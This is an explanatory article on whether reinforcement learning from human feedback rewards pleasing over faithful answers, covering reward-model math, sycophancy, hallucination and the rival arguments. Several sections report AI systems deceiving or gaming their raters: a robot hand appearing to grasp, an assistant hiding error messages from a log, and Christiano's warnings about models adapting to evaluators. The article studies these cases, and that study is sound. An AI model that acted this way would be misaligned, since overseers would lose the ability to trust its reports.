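# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a source of pleasing rather than faithful outputs in language models

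## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of which answers are better. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summarisation around 2019. It became famous with ChatGPT in late 2022. The method is useful because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

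The worry about the method starts from the fact that people pick the answer that seems good to them. An answer can seem good because it agrees with the reader, reads fluently or sounds confident, and an answer that wins approval in these ways is pleasing. A faithful answer matches the facts, or the document it summarises, and expresses no more confidence than the evidence supports. Many answers are both, and the dispute is over what training does when the more pleasing answer is the less faithful one.

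"Who invented the telescope?" is a convenient test case. A true answer has to include caveats, because nobody knows for certain. The earliest firm record is a 1608 patent application by the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lippershey, and rivals soon disputed his claim. A false answer, that Galileo invented it in 1609, can be much shorter. Galileo did build a telescope that year, but after hearing reports of the Dutch device. Both answers are easy to find on the web, and both can go through every stage of training.

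### From continuing text to answering questions

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The resulting pretrained model continues text plausibly and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rules on plant breeders' rights.

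At this stage, whether the model favours the Galileo answer or the Lippershey answer depends on how well each fits the text that people write, so being true helps an answer to the extent that writers tend to tell the truth. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the related complaint that the objective of matching human-written text does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms.

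Standard RLHF adds three steps after pretraining. The usual reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the pretrained model GPT-3, with about 40 contractors hired as raters. In the first step, imitation, raters wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model trained on these answers with much the same next-token objective as in pretraining. After this step, the model answers a question instead of rambling on from it. The model learns in the same way from every answer, though a rater who had looked up Lippershey might presumably write something different about the telescope than a rater working from memory.

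### Comparisons become scores

Writing good answers is slow, so in the next step raters only compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. They used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

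The link between comparisons and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired choices. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Rearranging the equation gives the gap between the scores as the logarithm of the odds, $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. If 70% of raters prefer the Galileo answer, its reward exceeds the Lippershey answer's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The gap is zero if raters split evenly and about 2.2 if 90% prefer the Galileo answer. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

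In practice a developer rarely has a hundred verdicts on one pair. Training minimises the average of $-\ln P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the verdicts. If 70% of the verdicts on a certain kind of pair go one way, the gap that minimises this loss for those pairs is again 0.85. The reward model therefore has to generalise from features that the preferred answers share to answers no rater compared.

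The formula contains no facts about telescopes. If 70% of raters had favoured Lippershey, the same arithmetic would have put that answer ahead by 0.85. The raters' reasons do not enter the formula either, so a rater who checked a history of optics counts the same as one who liked the shorter answer. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer in such data is often just the better of those on offer, and all of them may be wrong.

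Human judgements are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy when they had trained on those raters' data, and with 69.6% accuracy when they had not. The instructions also affect what the judgements measure. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in the training data, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

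### Optimising against the score

The last step needs no human raters. The language model answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the updated model's answers and repeat the process.

Left to run freely, this process finds the reward model's mistakes. The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and somewhere outside that set there will be strange text to which it happens to give a high score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the base model, meaning the model as it stood before the training stage in question (here, the one that imitation produced). Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

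$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability for it, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the penalty. It stops the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind on which the reward model trained. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF, as a guard against the exploitation of reward-model errors.

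The penalty depends on how much more likely an answer becomes than it was under the base model, so it can be small for an answer that was already common. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the base model gives the Galileo answer 40% of the time. Doubling that to 80% incurs a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 2$, or 0.07, against a reward advantage of 0.85. For an answer with the same advantage that the base model gives once in ten thousand tries, the penalty for reaching 80% is about 0.90, which exceeds the advantage. The penalty therefore works well against gibberish but does little to prevent a falsehood that was already likely under the base model.

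The penalty on drift may not be a strong defence in general. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the penalty and found that it acted much like stopping the training early. For a given amount of drift, the answers were no better with the penalty than without it. They warned that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

A developer can also apply the reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. If the developer then trains the language model on the top-scoring answers, the method is usually called rejection sampling. A larger N or a weaker drift penalty increases optimisation pressure, which is how strongly selection or training favours high-reward answers.

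If the model gives each telescope answer half the time and the Galileo answer scores higher, best-of-4 returns Lippershey only when all four attempts name him, so it returns Galileo about 94% of the time. With best-of-16, it returns Lippershey once in 65,536 times. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.04, from raters who split 51 to 49, would have the same effect as a gap of 0.85. Real answers differ in many ways at once and their scores overlap, so selection is less consistent in practice. Best-of-N also stays fairly close to the base model. Its KL divergence is $\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$, about 0.64 for four answers and only about 10 for 60,000, the largest N that Gao and colleagues tried. Reinforcement learning moved their models much further from the base model for a comparable gain in reward.

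### Correctness, approval and reward

Much confusion about RLHF comes from mixing up three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether people approve of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use a separate symbol for each in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and their programming task illustrates all three. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in a full suite, 34 tests on average, which people had written without time limits. Approval was the verdict of a student programmer who had ten minutes to inspect and run the code. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they built a substitute for the training reward. In a pilot, people had judged programs by writing two or three easy tests, so the substitute rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the suite.

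Wen and colleagues found that the training reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49. Reward signals are usually judged by their agreement with raters, and by that standard the two easy tests were a better choice than the full suite. According to Wen and colleagues, people under time pressure miss subtle errors and rely on shortcuts, and a reward fitted to their verdicts inherits these weaknesses.

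The reward model also adds errors of its own. To study these separately, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimised against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Because the gold model stood in for people, the experiment measured a gap between reward and approval. It did not measure the gap between approval and correctness, which would be unchanged even if a reward model copied the raters' preferences perfectly.

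### Names for the errors and the checks

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a student's guess on a hard exam question. The Galileo answer is a hallucination, and an invented quotation from Lippershey's patent application would be one too. The model could instead abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

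Sycophancy means endorsing a user's claim or self-image when the situation calls for correction. A model is sycophantic if it names Lippershey when asked neutrally who invented the telescope, but agrees with a user who writes "I'm fairly sure it was Galileo". Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same distinction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, excluding mistakes that a model would make without any hint of the user's opinion. An example of endorsing a self-image comes from April 2025, when a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

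Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model labels a hundred answers "90% sure" and about 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident. A model that knows little can still be well calibrated, provided its stated confidence is low.

An external check tests an answer against something outside the text and the impression it makes, such as a document, a program run or an outcome. An independent check is one whose mistakes come from a different source than the model's or the rater's. A web search for the telescope's inventor is an external check, but it may not be independent. If the search returns a page that repeats the legend that Galileo invented the telescope, and the model and the rater learned the legend from similar pages, the check confirms their error. The Dutch government's record of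 the 1608 patent application would be an independent check.

### What goes into the reward in 2026

Human comparisons were central to the InstructGPT recipe. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert treats RLHF as one component of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. The other components are training the model to imitate written answers, most of which are now machine-written, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for instance against a known solution. The final stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models. Some newer systems are built by training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten specialists.

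The comparisons often come from a judge, a model that grades another model's answers, in large part because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human data is noisy but has little bias, while model-generated data has little noise but more bias, so its errors are all in the same direction. Leading developers have not made public how they balance the two.

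For prompts without a checkable answer, developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt such as factual correctness, tone and presentation. Rubric scores can still track raw approval. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it, and rewards them for reproducing recorded pairwise preferences. Other systems blend several signals. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses fixed rules to combine rubric scores, an overall grade and the results of code-based tests, but has no explicit procedure for cases where they sharply disagree.

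## The case that human feedback rewards the appearance of truth

Critics of RLHF argue that every stage of the standard recipe selects for text that seems right, and that no stage compares the text with the world. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining selects a model for text that hangs together, whether or not the text is true.
2. Raters mostly judge the text in front of them.
3. The reward model learns from those judgements, and its only input is text.
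4. Optimisation makes some answers more common and others rarer, but they are all answers that the model could already give.
5. So RLHF adds no contact with the facts. It strengthens a standard of plausibility that the model already had.

Different critics supply different steps, and they disagree about how much of the blame belongs to RLHF.

### From plausible text to pleasing text

The case starts with pretraining. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argue in *Truth machines* that a text predictor often hits on truths but "ultimately has no procedure for verification". Whatever people write most often becomes the likely answer. When they asked InstructGPT the colour of a plane's black box, it answered black, a common but false belief (the boxes are typically bright orange). They also imagine a model trained only on European texts from before 1500. It would put the Earth at the centre of the universe,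 and they think it would never arrive at Copernicus's system. That last claim isn't obvious, since Copernicus worked largely from observations recorded in old books.

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters reward answers that are helpful, comprehensive and polished, and mark down answers that admit uncertainty. In one example, a user asks when a package will arrive, and a model with no access to shipping records replies that it should take three to five business days. The reply reads well, and a rater who can't see the records either has no reason to mark it down. DeVilling calls the result "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the model, so DeVilling's claim is that making an answer truer doesn't raise its reward.

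DeVilling also distinguishes a model's confidence from its wording. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and 35 are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it states all 50 flatly, as "The answer is X", readers can't tell that three in ten are wrong. RLHF could therefore make answers less faithful without making the model less accurate, by rewarding it for leaving out its uncertainty.

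*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no new data, and the evidence it cites about what raters prefer is thin. One example is a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over physicians' answers. The study didn't assess accuracy separately, so it can't show that the evaluators chose polish over truth. Step 2 depends on how raters weigh assurance against accuracy, which only measurement can establish.

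Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, compares steps 3 and 4 with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). AlphaGo played many games and was rewarded for winning. If it had been trained with RLHF, people would have looked at pairs of board positions and picked the one they liked better, perhaps 100,000 times. A reward model would have learned to imitate this "vibe check", and AlphaGo would have learned to reach positions that people like the look of. Karpathy doubts that it would have become very good at Go.

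Karpathy gives two reasons. People may like a position that doesn't lead to a win, and the program would soon learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. He considers the second problem much worse and says it forces developers to stop RLHF after some hundreds or thousands of steps. But the first problem matters more for explaining pleasing answers, because the second tends to end in gibberish such as "The the the the the", which people don't like and developers will notice at once.

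The claim that optimisation only reweights existing answers is nearly a mathematical fact about RLHF with a drift penalty. The language model that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that rises with the answer's reward, so an answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero.

However, step 5 doesn't follow from this. Suppose the base model names Lippershey as the telescope's inventor 60% of the time. Training can raise that to 95% without adding any new fact to the model, as long as raters favour that answer. If they favour it because they know some history, their choices carry information about the world, and that information reaches the model through the reward.

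Karpathy similarly grants that a reward model strong enough to detect when the language model makes things up can give those answers low scores, which teaches the language model to avoid factual claims when it is uncertain. The reward model can do this because it is itself a language model. This gives some protection against fabrication, but both models acquired much of their knowledge from the same kind of text, so they are likely to share misconceptions.

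### Indifference to truth

Several critics borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. On his account, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression, while a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the term "bullshit" to ChatGPT in 2024. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, their version for general readers in Scientific American, they object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world but has slipped up. They argue that a chatbot only ever produces text that sounds human, so it is bullshitting even when the text is true.

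Their argument is mostly about next-token prediction. They mention human trainers in one sentence, as people who judge whether the outputs "constitute sensible speech". On this account, RLHF is one more stage that fails to check for truth, added to a model that was already indifferent to it. DeVilling, by contrast, treats RLHF as the cause. If DeVilling is right, developers could fix much of the problem by changing what raters reward. If the indifference comes from pretraining, better instructions to raters might suppress some of the symptoms, but the underlying model would still be a text predictor.

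*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to Hicks, Humphries and Slater posted on a Springer Nature community site, objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't fit a system without agency. DeVilling avoids this objection by redefining bullshit as an assertion whose force depends on the payoff from impressing an audience and not on the evidence. This definition concerns a reward, which one can examine without deciding whether a chatbot cares about anything. It also makes the charge of bullshit easier to refute, because the charge fails wherever the audience's impression depends on the evidence.

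Human feedback clearly does reward truth in some cases. Munn and colleagues, who are otherwise among the critics, grant that raters' opinions of the best answer inevitably draw on reality. Raters know that objects fall downward and that unicorns are fantasy. In a small test reported in *Truth machines*, Munn and colleagues gave several sizes of GPT-3 and InstructGPT the words "Two plus two equals" 100 times and allowed one word in reply. The larger models were more likely to get it wrong, in some cases a quarter of the time. The error probably comes from George Orwell's *1984*, in which the Party can declare that two and two make five. Training with human feedback removed the error in all but one of the models. This is a very easy case, since every rater can add two and two, and the test doesn't separate the effect of imitating human answers from that of reinforcement learning. Still, people's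 knowledge corrected a falsehood that the models had learned through next-token prediction.

### When raters see only part of what happened

A rater can also understand a task and still reward a failure. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters could not tell the difference because they had no view from the side.

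*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions the hand as an early case of the problem and develops a general theory of it. Let $s$ be the full course of events and $G(s)$ its true value to the rater. The rater sees only part of $s$, forms a belief about what else might have happened, and judges by the expected value under that belief, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$ and trains the system to make its work look as good as possible.

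The rater can be wrong in two directions, by overestimating or by underestimating what the system did:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained system with an ideal one that maximises the true value $G$. A system shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more than they would the ideal system and also rate it higher. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than they would the ideal system, but its true value is lower.

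Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained the two ideas to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, since the house looks cleaner than it is. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it is overjustification. The parents get a more accurate idea of how much cleaning is going on, but the cleaning takes longer and interrupts them while they watch television.

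The main theorem applies when what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness. If the best system by RLHF's standard then looks better than the ideal system but is really worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definition $G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^+ - E^-$, which also holds for averages over everything a system does. If one system has a higher average $G_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower average $G$ than another, it must have a higher average $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average $E^-$, which is overjustification, or both.

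Lang and colleagues illustrate both with an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log of its work. In one example, the assistant has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips, and can choose to suppress error messages. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the assistant does best by hiding errors. In the other example, the package is NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. A rater who is too suspicious will take the lack of a message as a sign that the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant then does best by switching on detailed logging, which fills the log with text the rater doesn't want.

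Telling raters to be more sceptical may therefore only replace hidden errors with clutter. In simulations with an artificial rater, the assistant's behaviour switched at almost exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted. These results support the mathematics for two toy problems, but they provide little evidence about how often chatbots behave this way.

The theory extends fairly naturally to question answering, with the answer as the log and the facts as what the rater can't see. An invented citation would be like a suppressed error message. A long string of needless sources and qualifications, added to win over a wary rater, would be overjustification, like the broom in the living room. Filan pointed out that overjustification may not be so bad for people worried about what an AI system is doing, because it at least keeps them informed.

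This can happen without any intention to deceive. Emmons told Filan that the definitions were deliberately written without reference to a system's internal reasoning. If a model finds, by trial and error, a behaviour that leaves people with less accurate beliefs and earns more approval, training will reinforce it.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe about the things they can't see could correct for those beliefs when learning from their feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their toy problems in which standard RLHF failed, and the corrected method found the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so a developer can't learn from any number of comparisons how much the rater would mind the suppression. Real raters are also harder to model than artificial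 ones, because their beliefs differ and nobody has a full list of them.

Paul Christiano, whom Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) credits with inventing RLHF, has made a much more alarming version of the argument. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Part of the worry, according to Field (2026, *'Sock puppets'*), is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

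That goes well beyond DeVilling's charge of indifference to truth. A careful examiner can find out how often an indifferent model bluffs, because it will bluff during the test too, but a model that adapts to its examiner may behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders to help only for the next few generations of models.

### How often raters must catch a falsehood

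How far the argument holds for ordinary questions depends largely on one number, the share of false answers that raters catch. Take a model that isn't sure of an answer and can either guess or hedge. Its guess is right with probability $p$, raters catch a false answer with probability $d$, and a hedged answer wins approval with probability $h$. To keep things simple, raters give each answer a thumbs up or down, and they approve of every true answer. A guess then wins approval if it is right, or if it is wrong and nobody notices:

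$$p + (1-p)(1-d) = 1 - (1-p)d.$$

Training favours guessing when raters approve of guesses more often than hedged answers. Suppose the model's guesses are right 40% of the time ($p$) and raters approve of 60% of hedged answers ($h$). If raters catch 30% of false guesses and approve of all other guesses, a guess wins approval 82% of the time. If they catch 90%, that falls to 46%, and training favours hedging instead. Guessing and hedging win approval equally often when the share of false guesses caught is $d = (1-h)/(1-p)$, or about 67% here. Two developers could therefore use the same algorithm, and raters with the same taste for hedged answers, yet get opposite behaviour because one gave its raters more time or a search engine.

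At a detection rate of 30%, the problem is as bad as the critics suggest. Even a model with no chance of being right would win approval for 70% of its guesses, compared with 60% for hedging. But each percentage point of accuracy still adds $d$ percentage points of approval, here 0.3, so DeVilling's claim that truth carries no gradient is literally correct only if raters catch no errors.

Detection rates also vary from question to question. Suppose raters catch 90% of falsehoods on half of the questions and 10% on the other half, with $p$ and $h$ as before. If the reward model can distinguish the two groups, the language model learns to hedge on the first, where raters approve a guess 46% of the time, and to guess on the second, where they approve it 94% of the time. It would look careful to anyone who tested it on questions they could check. If the reward model can't distinguish the groups,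 the average detection rate of 50% applies to both, which gives a guess a 70% approval rate, and the language model guesses on everything.

DeVilling proposes rewarding "I don't know" when the model's confidence is low, which amounts to raising $h$. If raters still catch 30% of wrong answers but approve 85% of hedged ones, guessing earns more approval than hedging only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Approving hedged answers more often can therefore make up for poor detection, but only if the model has a usable estimate of its own chances. Raters would also have to approve a lot of hedging without knowing whether it was warranted.

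Raters sometimes reject a true answer because it looks wrong. If they do so with probability $f$, and reject a false answer with probability $d$, an extra percentage point of accuracy adds $d - f$ percentage points of approval, which can be negative. For example, raters who learned at school that Galileo invented the telescope might reject that false answer 10% of the time and the true answer, Lippershey, 40% of the time. The false answer then wins approval 90% of the time and the true one 60%, so when raters share a misconception, training on their feedback can make a model less accurate than it would be without that feedback.

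RLHF therefore does have an external check when a rater knows the answer or looks it up in a reliable source. The rater's verdict then ties the reward to the facts, even though the reward model itself receives only text. The description "no external check" is right when the rater can't find out the answer, as with the package that may or may not arrive in three to five days.

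## The case that human feedback makes models more truthful

Defenders of RLHF reply that critics blame the wrong stage of training. They say a model learns to make things up when it imitates written answers, and that reinforcement learning can teach it to stop. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) retold it at greater length.

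Goldberg wondered why anyone would use reinforcement learning when imitation is simpler and works well. One partial answer is that imitation shows a model only good answers. A model that has learned the Galileo legend may never be trained on an example that contradicts it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so it will eventually name Galileo and get a low score. Schulman went further and argued that imitation is harmful for some questions.

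### Imitating answers the model does not know

The argument concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory. Suppose a rater writes answers to two such questions. The first is who invented the telescope, which the model can already answer with "Lippershey" from pretraining. The second is when a small town's public library opened. The rater looks it up and writes "1911", but the opening date was not in the model's pretraining data.

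Imitation works as intended on the telescope question. It connects the question to something the model knows, so the model gets better at answering similar questions from memory. On the library question, the model has nothing to recall. It may memorise 1911, which does no harm but doesn't help with any other question. Or it may learn a more general lesson, most obviously that it should answer questions about obscure dates with a definite year. It will then give a year when a user asks about the next town's library, whether or not it knows the date.

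Although the rater's answer was true and carefully researched, it taught the model to fabricate. Asking raters to write "I don't know" where appropriate doesn't solve the problem, because they can't see which facts the model has learned. They could write "I don't know" for every question about small-town libraries, but then the model would also refuse the ones it could answer.

Some evidence supports this half of the argument. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of training finished language models on new facts. In one of them, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models may learn such facts more slowly than ones that fit their existing knowledge, and that after learning them, models may hallucinate more about previously learned facts.

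Goldberg points out that the same problem arises when a model imitates another model's answers. The two models have learned different facts, so the student learns to make up facts that only the teacher had learned, and may learn to decline questions that it could answer but the teacher couldn't. This matters more now than in 2023, since most of the answers that models imitate are machine-written.

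### Rewarding the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself. When asked about the telescope, it mostly says Lippershey and scores well. When asked about the library, it says 1904, then 1923, then 1897, and nearly always scores badly. Over thousands of such questions, it learns to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, without anyone having to find out in advance which questions it can answer correctly. To learn which questions to decline, the model needs some internal signal that separates recalled answers from guesses.

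The scores also have to be right. Goldberg suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. If these scores are 1, 0 and −3, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$ on average, which beats abstaining only when $p$ is above 75%. If the model is 95% likely to be right about the telescope and 2% likely to be right about the library, answering earns an average of 0.8 on the first question and −2.92 on the second.

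In standard RLHF, developers can't set these numbers directly, because the reward model learns them from raters' comparisons. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 80% of the time. By the log-odds formula, the gaps in reward are about 2.2 and 1.4. Ignoring the drift penalty, guessing has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when $2.2p > 1.4(1-p)$, or when the model has more than a 39% chance of being right. Raters who mostly reward honesty can therefore still train a model to guess when it is more likely to be wrong than right. To raise the threshold to 75%, they would have to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer about 99.9% of the time.

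Getting a model to start abstaining is also hard, because reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it. Goldberg suggests first training the model to imitate some examples of abstention, but warns that it may then abstain too often, and calls the problem an open research question.

### What happened to InstructGPT

The early evidence comes mainly from InstructGPT. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on human feedback improves truthfulness, but *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works* (2023) cites it as evidence that RLHF often makes hallucination worse.

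OpenAI used two measures. For "closed-domain" tasks such as summarising a document, raters marked whether an answer contained information that wasn't in the input. The other measure was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to tempt a model into common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of the models, gives these results, combined across model sizes:

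| | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

InstructGPT hallucinated on closed-domain tasks less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the model trained only by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues give a different rate for InstructGPT, 21%, in the full paper. It isn't clear why the figures differ, but with either one, InstructGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 and more than the imitation-only model.

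Schulman's argument doesn't cover these tasks, so the rise from 7.8% doesn't count against it. When everything the model needs is in the prompt, the rater and the model have the same facts, and Goldberg expects imitation to work very well, as it did here. Reinforcement learning then undid part of the gain, at a time when raters were instructed to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness. Length may also have played a part, because the answers contractors wrote for their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, and a model that imitates such short answers has less room to invent things.

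TruthfulQA is the better test of the argument, because the model has to answer from memory. Imitation did not improve the score, but reinforcement doubled it, roughly as Schulman would predict. In the paper's detailed results for the largest model, imitation raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but most of the additional true answers avoided the question. The share that were both true and informative rose only from GPT-3's 25% to 27%. After reinforcement, 71% of answers were true and 69% were both true and informative.

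These percentages come from automatic graders, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the graders overstated the gains from reinforcement. When people did the grading, the improvement was "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The results on abstention are mixed. Ouyang and colleagues added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. In a version of their largest model trained purely on the reward, the instruction raised the share of true answers from 76% to 94% but lowered the share that were both true and informative from 75% to 59%. A model that had learned to abstain should show this pattern, although it gave far fewer useful answers. The version they called InstructGPT was also trained on next-token prediction on pretraining text during reinforcement. With the same instruction,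 its share of true answers fell from 71% to 61%.

InstructGPT could also hedge on simple questions and accept false premises. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how often the model failed this way. They suspected that the excessive hedging came partly from their instruction to raters to reward humility. If so, the feedback had taught the model to sound uncertain without teaching it when uncertainty was warranted.

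### A contrary result from smaller models

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that TruthfulQA accuracy fell after training on human preferences. They used four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and about 100,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them further with either standard reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

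Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods, mostly because of the imitation stage. In the plot's caption, however, Li and colleagues write that truthfulness "slightly decreases". Both descriptions can be right if the 25% is a relative change, as their other results suggest. They report a 31% improvement on an ethics test where the error rate fell from 56.8% to an average of about 39%, a drop of about 17 percentage points. Calculated the same way, a drop in accuracy from 32% to 24% on TruthfulQA would be a 25% decrease. Each question had four or five options, so random guessing would score 20 to 25%, and models this small may not have scored much higher to begin with.

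The finding that imitation was to blame partly supports Schulman's account. The preferred answers in this dataset came from a language model, and each was only the better of two, so they may well have contained false claims or facts that the trained models didn't know. But on Schulman's account, reinforcement learning should then have repaired the damage, and it didn't.

The design of the study may explain part of this. The preference data was general-purpose and didn't particularly emphasize truth. The test was multiple-choice, so a model would have got no credit for learning to say "I don't know". Li and colleagues expected similar results from larger models, because earlier research hadn't found larger models to be inherently more trustworthy. InstructGPT is some evidence against that expectation, since its 6-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions both improved. Differences in the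 data and the test seem a more likely explanation than size, but no experiment has varied them one at a time on the same models.

### The dispute in 2026

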